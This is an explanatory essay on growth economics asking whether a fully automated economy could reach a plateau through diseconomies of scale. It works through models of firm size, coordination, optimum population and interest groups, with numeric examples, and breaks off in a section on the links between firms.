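# Can an Economy Grow Too Large to Keep Growing? Limits from Scale and the Prospect of a Plateau under Automation

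## What would it mean for growth to level off rather than accelerate?

Economic growth is an increase in an economy's output, which is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services it produces in a year. Economists usually measure a country's output as gross domestic product (GDP) and the world's as gross world product. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next.

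In many standard models of growth, output grows faster and faster once machines can do all the work that people now do. But organisations tend to get clumsy as they get big, and an economy may also have a size beyond which further expansion costs more than it brings in. In that case, growth would level off even with machines doing all the work.

Returns to scale describe how output responds when all inputs rise in the same proportion. If an economy doubles its workers, machines, buildings and land, returns are constant if output exactly doubles, increasing if it more than doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles. Total factor productivity, the usual measure of technology, is output per unit of all inputs combined. When it rises by 1%, the same people with the same machines produce 1% more.

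### Three paths

"Levelling off" can mean two different outcomes. Output can approach a ceiling as the growth rate falls to zero (a plateau in level), or it can keep growing at a roughly constant yearly percentage (a plateau in growth rate). A takeoff is a lasting rise in the growth rate, so that each doubling of output takes less time than the last.

The table gives an invented series for each path, starting from an output of 100. In the level column, output closes 2% of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 200 each year. In the growth rate column, output grows by 2% a year. In the takeoff column, annual growth is 2% in the first decade and doubles each decade, reaching 32% in the fifth.

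| Year | Plateau in level | Plateau in growth rate | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 118 | 122 | 122 |
| 20 | 133 | 149 | 180 |
| 30 | 145 | 181 | 390 |
| 40 | 155 | 221 | 1,719 |
| 50 | 164 | 269 | 27,600 |

After ten years, the economies in the table differ so little in size that an ordinary recession could hide the difference. After fifty years, the takeoff economy is about a hundred times as large as the steady one.

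An economy growing at 2% a year doubles its output in 35 years. Doubling takes about 14 years at 5% and roughly two years and eight months at 30%. Over 35 years, the 5% economy grows to five and a half times its initial size and the 30% economy to almost ten thousand times. The usual threshold for "explosive" growth is 30% a year, about ten times the rate in today's rich economies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as gross world product exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They use the earlier peak so that recovery from a crash does not count.

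The recent past looks like a plateau in the growth rate. A graph in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) shows that US income per person has stayed close to a trend of 2% annual growth since 1870, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Total output grew faster because the population also grew. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) nevertheless thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed growth up. In slides for a talk on the same subject, he also offers a gloomier reading, in which the great inventions kept growth from slowing and AI is merely the next of them.

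Steady growth looks less natural over a longer period. In *This Can't Go On*, the writer Holden Karnofsky starts his chart of the economy in 5000 BC instead of 1950, and the recent growth of a few percent a year appears as the near-vertical end of a long acceleration. Economists still dispute which curve fits the ancient data, which are poor. But growth certainly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, so a century and a half at 2% is weak evidence that the rate cannot change again.

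### Why scarce labour holds growth down

The standard explanation for steady growth starts from a simple model in Solow (1956), *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. In the model, an economy makes a single good from capital and labour, consumes part of it, and adds the rest to its stock of capital. Capital here means everything durable that people build to produce more, such as factories, vehicles and computers.

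A toy version with made-up numbers is enough to see the mechanism. Take an economy with a fixed number of workers, in which output (Y) is the cube root of the capital stock (K):

$$Y = K^{1/3}$$

The exponent means that 1% more capital raises output by about a third of a percent, and it roughly matches the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose the economy saves 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. When capital is 1, output is also 1. The economy adds 0.20 units of capital and loses 0.05, so capital grows by 15% and output by just under 5%.

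When capital reaches 8, output has only doubled, to 2, because each worker has eight times the equipment but can use only so much of it at once. The economy then adds 0.40 units of capital and loses 0.40 to wear, so growth stops.

Saving more raises the plateau but does not prevent it. If the economy saves 40% instead of 20%, output levels off at about 2.8 instead of 2. Solow's Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), described the general result that a country that permanently raises its saving rate will grow faster for a while and end up richer, but its permanent growth rate per worker depends entirely on technological progress. If the model includes a growing workforce, output grows as fast as the workforce, and steady improvements in technology add growth per worker. Together, they produce something like the 2% line.

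Growth fades in Solow's model because an economy can build more capital by saving but cannot add workers in the same way. The limit comes from the scarcity of one input, not from decreasing returns to scale. Solow assumed constant returns, so doubling both capital and workers doubles output, whatever the economy's size.

### What changes when machines replace workers

If machines can do everything a worker does, the scarce input becomes something that a factory can make. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models with advanced AI, start from the extreme case in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

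$$Y = AK + BL$$

L is the number of workers and B is what each can produce. A is what a unit of capital can produce or, if the economy uses its machines to build more machines, how many new ones each can make in a year. As capital (K) accumulates, human workers contribute a negligible share of output, and output is close to A times K. Economists call this an AK model.

If A is 1 in the toy economy and saving and wear stay the same, growth with capital at 1 is 15%, as before (0.20 added, 0.05 lost). With capital at 8, output is 8 instead of 2, so the economy adds 1.60 and loses 0.40, and growth is still 15%. Output doubles about every five years, indefinitely, even without any improvement in technology. Solow's 1956 paper included an example of this sort, in which capital replaced labour well enough that the economy never settled to the growth rate of its workforce.

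Removing the brake does not by itself make an economy grow fast, though. If a dollar of capital yields only a third of a dollar of output a year, roughly the ratio in rich countries now, the same rates of saving and wear give growth of 1.7%. The speed depends on how cheaply machines can do a worker's job. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a machine worker would cost about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that price, their model economy grows by more than 30% a year if it saves at least a fifth of its output, with technology frozen and constant returns to scale. The result assumes that software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does and that capital wears out at a rate far below 30% a year. The second assumption seems generous for computer chips.

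Improving technology turns fast growth into accelerating growth. If A doubles in the toy economy, growth rises from 15% to 35%. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next. Machines might also do the research that raises A, in which case more output funds more machines, which do more research, and the better technology raises output again. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) contains a related loop between capital and the data that allow machines to take over more tasks. In its model, either one alone can produce only finite growth, but together they make output infinite in finite time. No real economy can produce infinite output, so this result is best read as growth speeding up until something outside the model limits it.

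Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) note that in the simplest model, more automation raises both capital's share of income and long-run growth, yet both were stable in the twentieth century despite a great deal of automation. The most likely explanation is that automation has so far been partial. As long as production needs some human work that machines cannot do, people remain the scarce input and continue to limit growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise argues that human thinking remains the bottleneck as long as AI is only a tool. Once human thinking is no longer essential, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and growth probably accelerates because people can build more capital.

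That is why the argument depends on full automation, meaning machines that can do every task in production and research at no more than the cost of a human worker. Experts disagree about what would follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

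### Could size put a new brake in place of the old one?

Physics certainly limits growth too, but in a different way. Karnofsky points out that 8,200 years of 2% growth would multiply the economy by about 3×10<sup>70</sup>, while the galaxy probably holds fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so every atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Some readers replied that creativity might keep raising the quality of life without using more material, an objection Karnofsky takes up in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Others thought the date too distant to matter, a reaction he discusses in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*. That reaction seems fair for the coming decades, since even an economy that doubled every year could take up to 250 years to reach the same limit. Energy is a tighter constraint. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy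 at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, a margin of five thousand would last about 430 years at 2% growth but only about 32 years at 30%. Physical limits could therefore end a takeoff fairly soon after it began, but they give no reason to expect growth to stall in an economy ten or a hundred times the size of today's.

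An endogenous limit, one that comes from the economy's own size or structure, could make growth level off. Such a limit can be stated exactly using the scale exponent, *a*, which is the percentage by which output rises when all reproducible inputs (those the economy can make more of) rise by 1% and technology stays the same. In the toy economy, *a* is one third with human workers. Full automation raises it to 1, provided that an economy can always double its output by building a second copy of everything it has. The question is whether size itself could pull *a* far enough below 1 to matter, for instance by raising the cost of coordinating many specialists' work.

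"Far enough" is a demanding condition. If *a* is 0.9 in the toy economy, with the same saving and wear and no technological progress, output reaches a ceiling only at about 262,000 times its starting size.

If technology keeps improving at a steady rate, a mild brake makes the growth rate level off instead, possibly at a very high level. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so each extra 1% of output pays for capital that adds another *a* percent. These rounds add up to a growth rate equal to productivity growth divided by 1 − *a*. With *a* at one third, productivity growth of 1.3% a year gives output growth of 2%. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land and other natural resources, with 5% of income, are the only input that machines cannot replace or multiply. That puts *a* at 0.95, and the same productivity growth then gives steady output growth of 26% a year, 13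 times the earlier rate. If machines also speed up research, *a* has to be lower still to prevent a takeoff.

Firms seem to run into limits of size, but an economy need not have the same limits. Solow argued in a 1956 footnote that even if each firm's costs rise beyond some best size, total output can grow through the entry of more firms of that size, so the economy as a whole keeps constant returns to scale. He assumed pure competition between identical firms and acknowledged that the argument fails under monopolistic competition, where each firm has some power over its own price. Under his assumptions, a limit on the whole economy has to come from something that adding more firms cannot overcome, such as the cost of connecting them to one another.

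## Why do firms stop growing?

A firm that dominates its market can charge more, so its owners always have a reason to expand. Canback notes in *Limits of Firm Size* that if size had no disadvantages, industries would keep concentrating until only one firm remained. Economists have tried since the 1930s to explain why this doesn't happen. Most look for something a firm cannot get more of as it grows, but several of the proposed limits disappear if the assumptions change slightly.

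### The cost of one more transaction

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) began by asking why firms exist, given that markets can coordinate production through prices without anyone giving orders. He answered that using a market has costs. A furniture maker who hires a haulier for every load has to find out the going price and agree a contract each time. Employing a driver replaces those contracts with one, in which the driver agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

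Coase then asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. He argued that a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as arranging it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. If a market deal costs $10 to arrange, and a firm spends $4 managing its hundredth internal transaction and $10 managing its thousandth, the firm stops growing at about a thousand transactions.

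The limit depends on internal costs rising as a firm grows, and Coase suggested three reasons why they might. Extra transactions may become harder to manage, the person in charge may make more mistakes about where people and equipment are most useful, and some people may accept less pay to work in a small firm. He expected the first two problems to get worse as a firm's activities became more scattered, more varied and more exposed to changing prices. Rising costs in a single line of business are not enough to stop a firm from growing, because it can add a different product instead.

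Better communication could raise or lower the limit on firm size. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge firms by making distant operations easier to manage, but he added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it cut the cost of using markets by more than the cost of managing.

Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, remarked that this line of thought began as a tautology. The criticism is fair up to a point, because Coase's rule can identify where a firm stops growing once both costs are known, but predicting the firm's size requires a separate theory of why the internal cost rises.

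Nicholas Kaldor offered an explanation in *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1934), three years before Coase. A growing firm can hire more workers, buy more machines and appoint more supervisors. Kaldor argued that it cannot add coordinating ability in the same way, because deciding how to use one resource means comparing that use with all the others, so every decision has to pass through a single management. Adding other inputs while coordinating ability stays fixed brings diminishing returns, much as adding machines does in Solow's economy with a fixed workforce.

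Kaldor also argued that in an unchanging world, a firm would eventually find the best plan and, with nothing left to coordinate, could grow indefinitely. His limit therefore depends on how often circumstances change, and they would presumably change very often in an economy growing at 30% a year.

### Losses down the chain of command

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical control and optimum firm size*, turned the idea into a model that can be used to calculate the optimum size. He started from experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch of an owl, and the last sketch was recognisably a cat. Williamson thought that large firms similarly lose some information at each layer of management as facts travel up and instructions travel down.

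The model has few parts. Each manager can supervise only a certain number of people, the span of control (*s*). A firm with *n* layers has one person at the top, *s* people in the second layer, *s*² in the third, and *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup> production workers at the bottom. At each step down, subordinates carry out only a fraction (α) of what their superior intended, so the fraction that reaches the bottom is α<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If a fully directed worker makes one unit, output is

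$$Q = (\alpha s)^{n-1}$$

Production workers earn a wage *w*, and people in each layer earn β times as much as those just below them. Each unit sells for *P* after the cost of materials. In a large firm, profit is then very nearly

$$P(\alpha s)^{n-1} - w\,\frac{s^n}{s-\beta}$$

Finding the value of *n* at which profit stops rising gives the best number of layers, in the form in which Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, restates it:

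$$n^* = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln \alpha}\left[\ln\frac{w}{P} + \ln\frac{s}{s-\beta} + \ln\frac{\ln s}{\ln(\alpha s)}\right]$$

In a made-up firm, every manager supervises ten people, each layer loses a tenth of what its superior intended, and each promotion raises pay by half. A fully directed worker produces goods worth twice a production worker's wage. The terms in the bracket are −0.693, 0.163 and 0.047, which add up to −0.484. Dividing by the logarithm of 0.9, which is −0.105, gives 4.6, and adding one gives the best number of layers, 5.6. A real firm needs a whole number of layers, and the table shows which is best. Money is in units of a production worker's wage.

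| Layers | Production workers | Share of intentions reaching them | Revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 81% | 162 | 117 | 45 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | 1,458 | 1,176 | 282 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | 13,122 | 11,764 | 1,358 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | 118,098 | 117,646 | 452 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 1,062,882 | 1,176,469 | −113,587 |

In Williamson's model, the firm does best with five layers and 10,000 production workers. It stops growing there because revenue per production worker falls as layers are added, from 1.31 with five layers to 1.06 with seven. Total wages, including those of managers, stay at about 1.18 per production worker however many layers there are. Martin Beckmann noticed in 1960 that wages per production worker level off in this way and concluded that administrative costs could not limit a firm's size, as Goubko and Mishin report in *Optimal Hierarchies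 in Firms*.

These diseconomies of scale are surprisingly mild. Ten times as many people produce nine times as much, so the firm's scale exponent is about 0.95, and doubling the staff raises output by 94%. Such a small loss can stop the firm from growing because the firm pays every additional worker the full market wage, however little of the original plan reaches them.

The best size is also extremely sensitive to the fraction that survives each layer. With the other numbers unchanged, the best size is 100 production workers if 20% is lost per layer, and ten billion, more than the world's population, if 5% is lost. If the loss stays at 10% but each manager supervises five people instead of ten, the best size falls to 25 production workers. The model can therefore explain why firms have a limit but can hardly predict what that limit is. In the model of the firm in *Organizing Intelligence*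 (2026), competence likewise raises output at every size, while coordination governs what happens as the firm becomes large.

Williamson's limit depends entirely on the assumptions that α is below 1 at every layer and that nobody corrects the errors. As α approaches 1, the best firm size goes to infinity. In a second version of the model, α falls as managers take on more subordinates, so the firm has to weigh wider spans against more layers. Mookherjee points out that even this version doesn't explain why the loss occurs.

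Two of Williamson's defenders think that firms can never close the gap. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulated a boss who needs good information to ask for good information, so errors compound. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions, even though the firm was not growing. This is weak evidence because control did not collapse in their earlier version, in which the quality of answers fell in proportion to the quality of requests. They considered that assumption unrealistic, so they made distortion grow more than proportionally.

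### Can supervision be copied?

Subordinates may also do less than their boss intended because they prefer not to work hard. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz modeled this in 1978, hoping to explain the losses that Williamson had assumed, and found that the limit on firm size disappeared.

If a firm's owner inspects workers at random and docks the pay of those caught shirking, each worker faces a smaller chance of inspection as the firm grows, and so works less. A firm with a single supervisor therefore has a most profitable size. But the owner can hire supervisors and inspect them in the same way. If supervisors respond to the same pay and chance of inspection as workers do, the arrangement works for every layer. If supervising ten people also earns the owner more than doing production work would, every new layer of supervisors, with ten people under each, is worth adding, and profit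 grows without limit.

The result depends on random inspection. If employees know when someone will be watching, they work only during those hours, so each hour of work requires an hour of supervision. Each hour of supervision requires another from the layer above, until the owner runs out of time.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the result, citing Camacho and White's 1981 mathematical refutation, but Mookherjee reports that the result holds in several more realistic models. Collusion between supervisors and workers can restore the limit, but not if supervisors have overlapping areas and check one another's reports. The firm can then expand horizontally instead of adding levels.

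Surveys even disagree about what some of these models show. In a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian, every supervisor's effort directly multiplies the firm's output. Mookherjee says this limits the firm's size if nobody can work at full effort, but he objects that Qian never explains why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its influence on subordinates. Goubko and Mishin read the same paper as showing that profit keeps rising with size. In their own model, firm size has a limit only if a manager's cost rises more than in proportion to the size of the manager's unit. They cite evidence that a 1% larger unit raises a manager's pay by only 0.2% to 0.4%, well below the increase of more than 1% that a limit would require.

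The incentive models therefore support a limit on firm size less strongly than common complaints about bureaucracy would suggest. They do not refute Williamson's point about garbled messages, however, because supervisors in most of these models report what they see honestly and accurately.

### Scarce talent and scarce knowledge

Robert Lucas, in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978), argued that the manager's talent limits a firm's size. People differ in how well they would run a firm, and each chooses between managing one and working for somebody else. A talented manager makes every employee more productive, but this benefit shrinks as the firm grows.

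In a simple version, a firm's output equals the manager's talent multiplied by the number of workers raised to the power 0.85. Each manager hires until one more worker adds only as much as the market wage, so a manager with 10% more talent than a competitor hires 89% more workers. If the power is 0.95, the same difference in talent makes the firm almost seven times as large as the competitor's, and as the power approaches 1, the best manager ends up employing everyone. The limit on firm size thus depends on a manager's talent having less effect as it is spread over more people, and any tool that prevented this would remove the limit.

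In this model, managers' talent limits the size of each firm but not of the economy, since a larger population has more good managers to set up firms. Economists still use the model. Petit, Almunia and colleagues (2026), for example, use it as one of two standard models of how firms enter and grow, with parameters fitted to Spanish firms. They find that when each firm has decreasing returns, policies that draw in enough new firms can raise total productivity even while they misallocate workers and capital.

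In Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the scarce resource is the time of people who can solve unusual problems. Production workers learn to handle common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who passes the hardest ones further up. No one has to learn to solve every problem, but each request for help takes up a manager's time.

Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and can solve 80% of them, while a manager needs half an hour for each problem the workers pass up. Ten workers then keep one manager fully occupied. If managers solve three quarters of what they receive, a senior manager who also needs half an hour per problem can serve four managers and their forty workers. If faster communication halved the time each request takes, managers at both levels could serve twice as many workers. Faster communication also makes it worthwhile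 for workers to learn less and ask more.

Garicano's model determines the relative sizes of a firm's layers but not the firm's total size, because doubling the number of people in every layer doubles output. The model limits the firm's size only if we also assume that there must be one person at the top whose hours and knowledge can't be duplicated. That assumption is plausible for a human founder, but much less plausible for a firm staffed by AI that can be copied.

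### Splitting the firm into divisions

The usual objection to all these limits is that a large firm can give each product or region to a division with its own managers, so that headquarters only allocates money and judges results. Economists call this the multidivisional form.

The objection looks strong in Williamson's own model. In the example above, a firm with 100,000 production workers and six layers earns 452. Suppose its head instead leaves ten divisions alone, each organised like the best five-layer firm. The divisions together earn 13,582, from which the firm pays only the head's salary of about 8, and it could keep adding divisions forever.

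But a head who never intervenes adds nothing to what ten separate firms would have earned. To make the combination worthwhile, the head has to intervene when coordination helps and stay out otherwise. Williamson called this selective intervention. If it worked, a large firm could match a group of small ones in every situation and beat them in some, so no firm would be too big.

His reply, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), was that headquarters cannot credibly promise to stay out. An owner who sells her company and stays on to run it as a division may keep a contract that pays her according to the division's profit, but she no longer owns its equipment, so she has less reason to look after it. Headquarters can also reduce the profit on which her pay depends by changing the prices at which divisions sell to each other or the way it divides shared costs. Because she can foresee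 this, the contract motivates her less than ownership did. Headquarters can respond with a salary and closer supervision, but then the division loses some of the drive it had as an independent firm, and division heads have reason to spend time lobbying for favourable treatment.

Williamson accepted that divisions help. According to Canback's summary in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, he later held that the multidivisional form moderates the disadvantages of size, which come from distorted communication, weak incentives for employees, insulated bureaucracies and the effect of specialisation on the working atmosphere. The 1967 model includes only the first of these. The reply would no longer be persuasive if headquarters could bind itself to rules it could not bend, or if division heads wanted what headquarters wanted, but both are hard to arrange among people.

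### Choosing how far a firm can scale

Unlike the models discussed so far, *Endogenous Returns to Scale* (Kopytov, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Xu, 2026) lets firms choose how quickly the losses from size set in. A scalable technology makes it easier to expand output but is less effective at small scale. A ready-meal factory differs from a restaurant kitchen in roughly this way.

Suppose a firm with n workers can produce n^0.8 units with one technology or 0.5 × n^0.9 units with a more scalable one. With 100 workers, the first makes about 40 units and the second about 32. Output is equal at 1,024 workers, so only a firm that expects to grow beyond that size has reason to choose the second. With 10,000 workers, the second makes about 1,990 units and the first about 1,585.

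In the model, more productive firms adopt more scalable technologies and grow disproportionately large, and GDP rises as workers and capital move to them. As productivity improves across the economy, firms choose more scalable technologies, which lowers the prices of the goods they sell to one another. Cheaper inputs make scalable technologies worthwhile for other firms too. The limit on firm size rises as the economy grows, and GDP grows faster than it would if firms could not choose how scalable their technology is.

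This speeds up growth rather than slowing it. Kopytov and colleagues find that the effect is quantitatively significant when they fit the model to data, though a higher growth rate does not amount to a takeoff. In line with this, Hubmer, Chan and colleagues find in *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* that larger firms have higher returns to scale, using evidence from thirteen countries. Total factor productivity rises with size only up to the largest tenth of firms and then declines, so the largest firms seem to owe their size more to technologies that scale well than to getting more out of each input.

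## Can an economy be too large in the way a firm can?

No company has ever grown until it made everything. Many of the proposed reasons, such as garbled messages and limited managerial attention, come from people working together. An economy also depends on people working together, on a far larger scale, so if size makes firms less efficient, it might eventually do the same to economies.

The software engineer snewman told a version of this argument as a parable in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay posted on LessWrong when GPT-4 was current. A small manufacturer hires engineers, who find cheaper ways to make its products. It spends the extra profit on more engineers, and keeps doing so until it supplies the whole Earth and starts colonising other planets. Real companies also reinvest in research, but none has come close to this. The essay's explanation is that a dollar of research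 may return less than a dollar. A company that spends $10 million a year making widgets might pay $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The $300,000 it saves each year would take more than sixteen years to cover the cost, leaving nothing to speed up its research.

The essay gives other examples of the same pattern. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, and better chips run the software that designs chips, but neither feedback loop has produced runaway growth. Smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 to about 2015, then flattened as the market filled up. Growth of this kind follows an S-curve, the first half of which looks like exponential growth. By the same argument, even a real acceleration in an automated economy could be the first half of an S-curve, and the early data would not show when growth would slow.

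One reader objected that the parable ignores the known reasons firms stay small. Antitrust law stops some of them from growing, extra layers of management weaken incentives, and markets often do better than hierarchies. Uber could be much bigger if it employed its drivers and owned their cars, but it prefers to leave that part of the business to the market. The essay's author replied that the claim was only that feedback loops can flatten, not that they must. snewman later judged these views mostly compatible with those of the forecaster Davidson, whose median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them.

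The reply is fair, but it understates how much the Uber example weakens the analogy, because Uber's choice limits the company's own size without limiting the number of taxi rides.

The widget calculation also looks different for a whole economy. If ten companies of the same size adopt the new process, it saves $3 million a year and pays for itself in twenty months. Howitt's *Coordination Issues in Long-Run Growth* cites evidence that a country's productivity growth depends less on its own research spending than on that of its main trading partners. But inventors ignore the losses they cause when their inventions make other people's equipment obsolete, so the return to society isn't always higher than the return to the company. Either way, assuming that an economy behaves like a single company is a fallacy of composition.

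The smartphone example has a similar problem. A phone maker can run out of customers, but in an economy total income rises with total output, and people who have enough phones can buy something else.

### Adding firms instead of enlarging them

The replication argument starts from an imaginary island with its own people, machines, land and knowledge. Put an exact copy of it elsewhere in the ocean, and the two islands together produce twice as much as one. They can also trade, but they need to do so only if it benefits them. Doubling every input should therefore at least double output:

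$$F(2X) \ge 2F(X)$$

Here X is the whole list of inputs, and F(X) is the most an economy can produce with them. If the inequality holds, and if machines and everything else on the island can be reproduced, the scale exponent of a fully automated economy cannot stay below 1.

A limit on the size of each firm does not affect this argument, as Solow implied in his footnote about new firms entering. In the made-up example based on Williamson's model, the most profitable firm had 10,000 production workers, and an economy could keep adding firms of that size without reducing output per worker.

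The "at least" in the replication argument assumes that the two copies can avoid each other whenever contact would do harm. Separate islands can do this, but two halves of one country share a government, a currency and laws, so each has to live with decisions made partly for the other. Williamson's objection to selective intervention, that a firm's headquarters cannot credibly promise to stay out, also applies to governments. The replication argument is therefore stronger for an economy that can split into independent parts than for one that expands under a single authority.

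### Coordination without a common manager

Separate firms also have to coordinate their work. Kaldor thought that coordination within a firm had to pass through a single management. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind could coordinate a whole economy and that none needed to.

Hayek's reason was that much useful knowledge is local and temporary. A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about short-lived opportunities. A central office could not collect such facts in time. To compile statistics, it would also have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

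Prices avoid the problem. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises, and firms that use tin cut back or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer, so their users adjust as well. Almost none of these firms know why tin became scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that passes on only the most essential information, and only to the people concerned.

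A firm that buys tin has to watch the price of tin whether a thousand other firms use it or a million. The work of staying informed therefore depends on how many goods the firm deals in, not on how many firms the economy has. Hayek described the task as extending the use of resources "beyond the span of the control of any one mind".

Tin is an easy case, though, since one ingot is much like another. An aircraft maker ordering a wing also needs drawings, inspections and a long contract, and its supplier can learn very little from the price alone. Hayek acknowledged that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that prices work less well when they are rigid.

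Howitt points out that grocers, car dealers and other specialist traders do most of the work of setting prices. They also hold stocks and make it easier to find a buyer or seller. In a computer simulation he built with Robert Clower, people who could gain from trade but knew little about one another sometimes opened shops. A stable network of shops often emerged, though no one in the simulation understood the whole system. Whenever it did, one good came to serve as money in every transaction. The result supports Hayek's claim that coordination can arise without a planner, but it doesn't show that coordination costs no more per firm in a large economy than in a small one.

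Howitt worries more about the speed of change than about the size of the economy. Modern market economies usually stay within five or ten percent of full employment. But each major invention upsets people's plans and devalues what they know, and any self-correcting system must have a limit to the shocks it can absorb. In a model he fitted to US data, a new technology makes research 50% more productive until overall productivity has doubled. Output per person ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but it first falls below its old path for about two decades because existing equipment and skills become obsolete so quickly.

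If a limit of this sort exists, it would produce a plateau in the growth rate, not in the level of output. An economy could reach any size, as long as it did not change too fast.

### What a second economy could not copy

Replication fails if the copy lacks something the original had, such as land. This is ordinary scarcity, like the fixed workforce in Solow's model, and it would slow growth even if coordination required no resources.

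Laws are easier to share than land, because twice as many firms can follow the same rules without using them up. A country can also train more judges, but only a single body, such as a supreme court or a legislature, can decide some questions. If the number of those questions rises with the number of firms, the queue gets longer. A country can let its regions decide instead, but then firms that operate in several regions have to comply with several sets of rules.

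Infrastructure falls somewhere in between. A country can build a second harbour, though the best site is already in use. It can also build a second power grid, but two grids are usually more useful if they are connected, and then somebody has to manage them jointly.

Economists once used the theory of optimum population to explain how such gains and losses balance. The optimum is the number of people at which output per head is highest, given existing knowledge and equipment. McNicoll, in *Optimum Population*, explains that output per worker might rise at first as workers are added, because they can divide the labour more finely. It eventually falls because more workers share the same land.

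The English economist Edwin Cannan thought this applied to every industry, not just farming, so industry as a whole must also have a point of maximum return. He insisted that this point moves, as it had when crop rotation and railways shifted it towards larger populations. The world of his day might therefore not be overpopulated, even if it had been in some past age with less than a tenth as many people.

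The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell was gloomier. According to Lundahl, in *Knut Wicksell on the Causes of Poverty and its Remedy*, he believed that Europe had already passed its optimum population and that neither trade, emigration nor technical progress would solve the problem. He considered population important enough to make it the first chapter of his economics textbook.

Total output can keep growing after a country's population passes the optimum. If each person in a hypothetical country of N million people produces 20N − N² units a year, output per head peaks at 100 units when the population is 10 million, and total output is 1,000 million units. At 13 million people, the country is too large by Wicksell's standard because output per head has fallen to 91 units, but total output has risen to 1,183 million.

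The theory fell out of favour because nobody could say where the optimum was. Lundahl reports that Gunnar and Alva Myrdal dismissed it in 1934 as speculation that assumed technical progress would end. McNicoll likewise observes that an optimum exists only if other things stay equal, and new technology keeps changing them. Trade makes the optimum even harder to define, since a crowded country can import what its land cannot supply. The Myrdals' objection applies to any proposed best size for an economy, because if that size grows faster than the economy does, the economy never reaches it.

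### Lobbies that build up over time

An economy might also accumulate organisations that profit from holding it back, as Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). His argument rests on a calculation about who gains from lobbying.

An industry that earns 1% of national income would gain about $1 million from a reform that adds $100 million to national income, so it has no reason to spend $2 million campaigning for the reform. Restrictions on imports might bring it $10 million while costing the country $50 million. The industry would bear only about half a million of that cost, so it would profit from spending the $2 million to campaign for the restrictions. In an example from Econlib, steel producers win protection from imports, and then other industries notice and ask for the same, starting with restrictions on imported tyres.

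*Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) gives Olson's reason for expecting the problem to get worse with time. Everyone in an industry benefits from its lobby, including those who contribute nothing, so even small groups find it hard to organise, but over the years more and more of them succeed.

Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists among Olson's conclusions that such groups decide slowly and delay the adoption of new technology. It also quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on parklets, small public seating areas that replace parking spaces. Officials have to consider fire safety, lost revenue for San Francisco's transport agency and access for disabled people. None of these concerns is unreasonable, but Klein thinks the process produces a result nearly everyone dislikes.

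Olson's own statistical evidence came from US states. Older states had more union members and slower income growth. He counted the former Confederate states as starting afresh after the Civil War. The correlation is suggestive at best, because younger states may have grown faster for other reasons, such as starting out poorer. In a review of more than 50 works, Heckelman found the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported". He also noted that only a handful of studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate more interest groups.

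Olson's theory concerns an economy's age, not its size. An economy growing at 30% a year would become a thousand times larger in about 26 years, which leaves little time for new lobbies to form. Existing lobbies could still delay automation at first, so the theory is a better reason to expect a slow start than a plateau at some great size. Olson also did not think the damage had to be permanent. He expected growth to be fastest where an upheaval had recently removed the old groups and people expected stability to follow.

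### Counting the links between firms

The connections between firms are a more promising source of a limit that depends on size. An economy of 1,000 firms, each with 50 trading partners, has 25,000 links, because two firms share each link. If the number of firms doubles and each still has 50 partners, the number of links doubles to 50,000. The total cost of maintaining them also doubles, but twice as many firms share it, so the cost per firm is unchanged.

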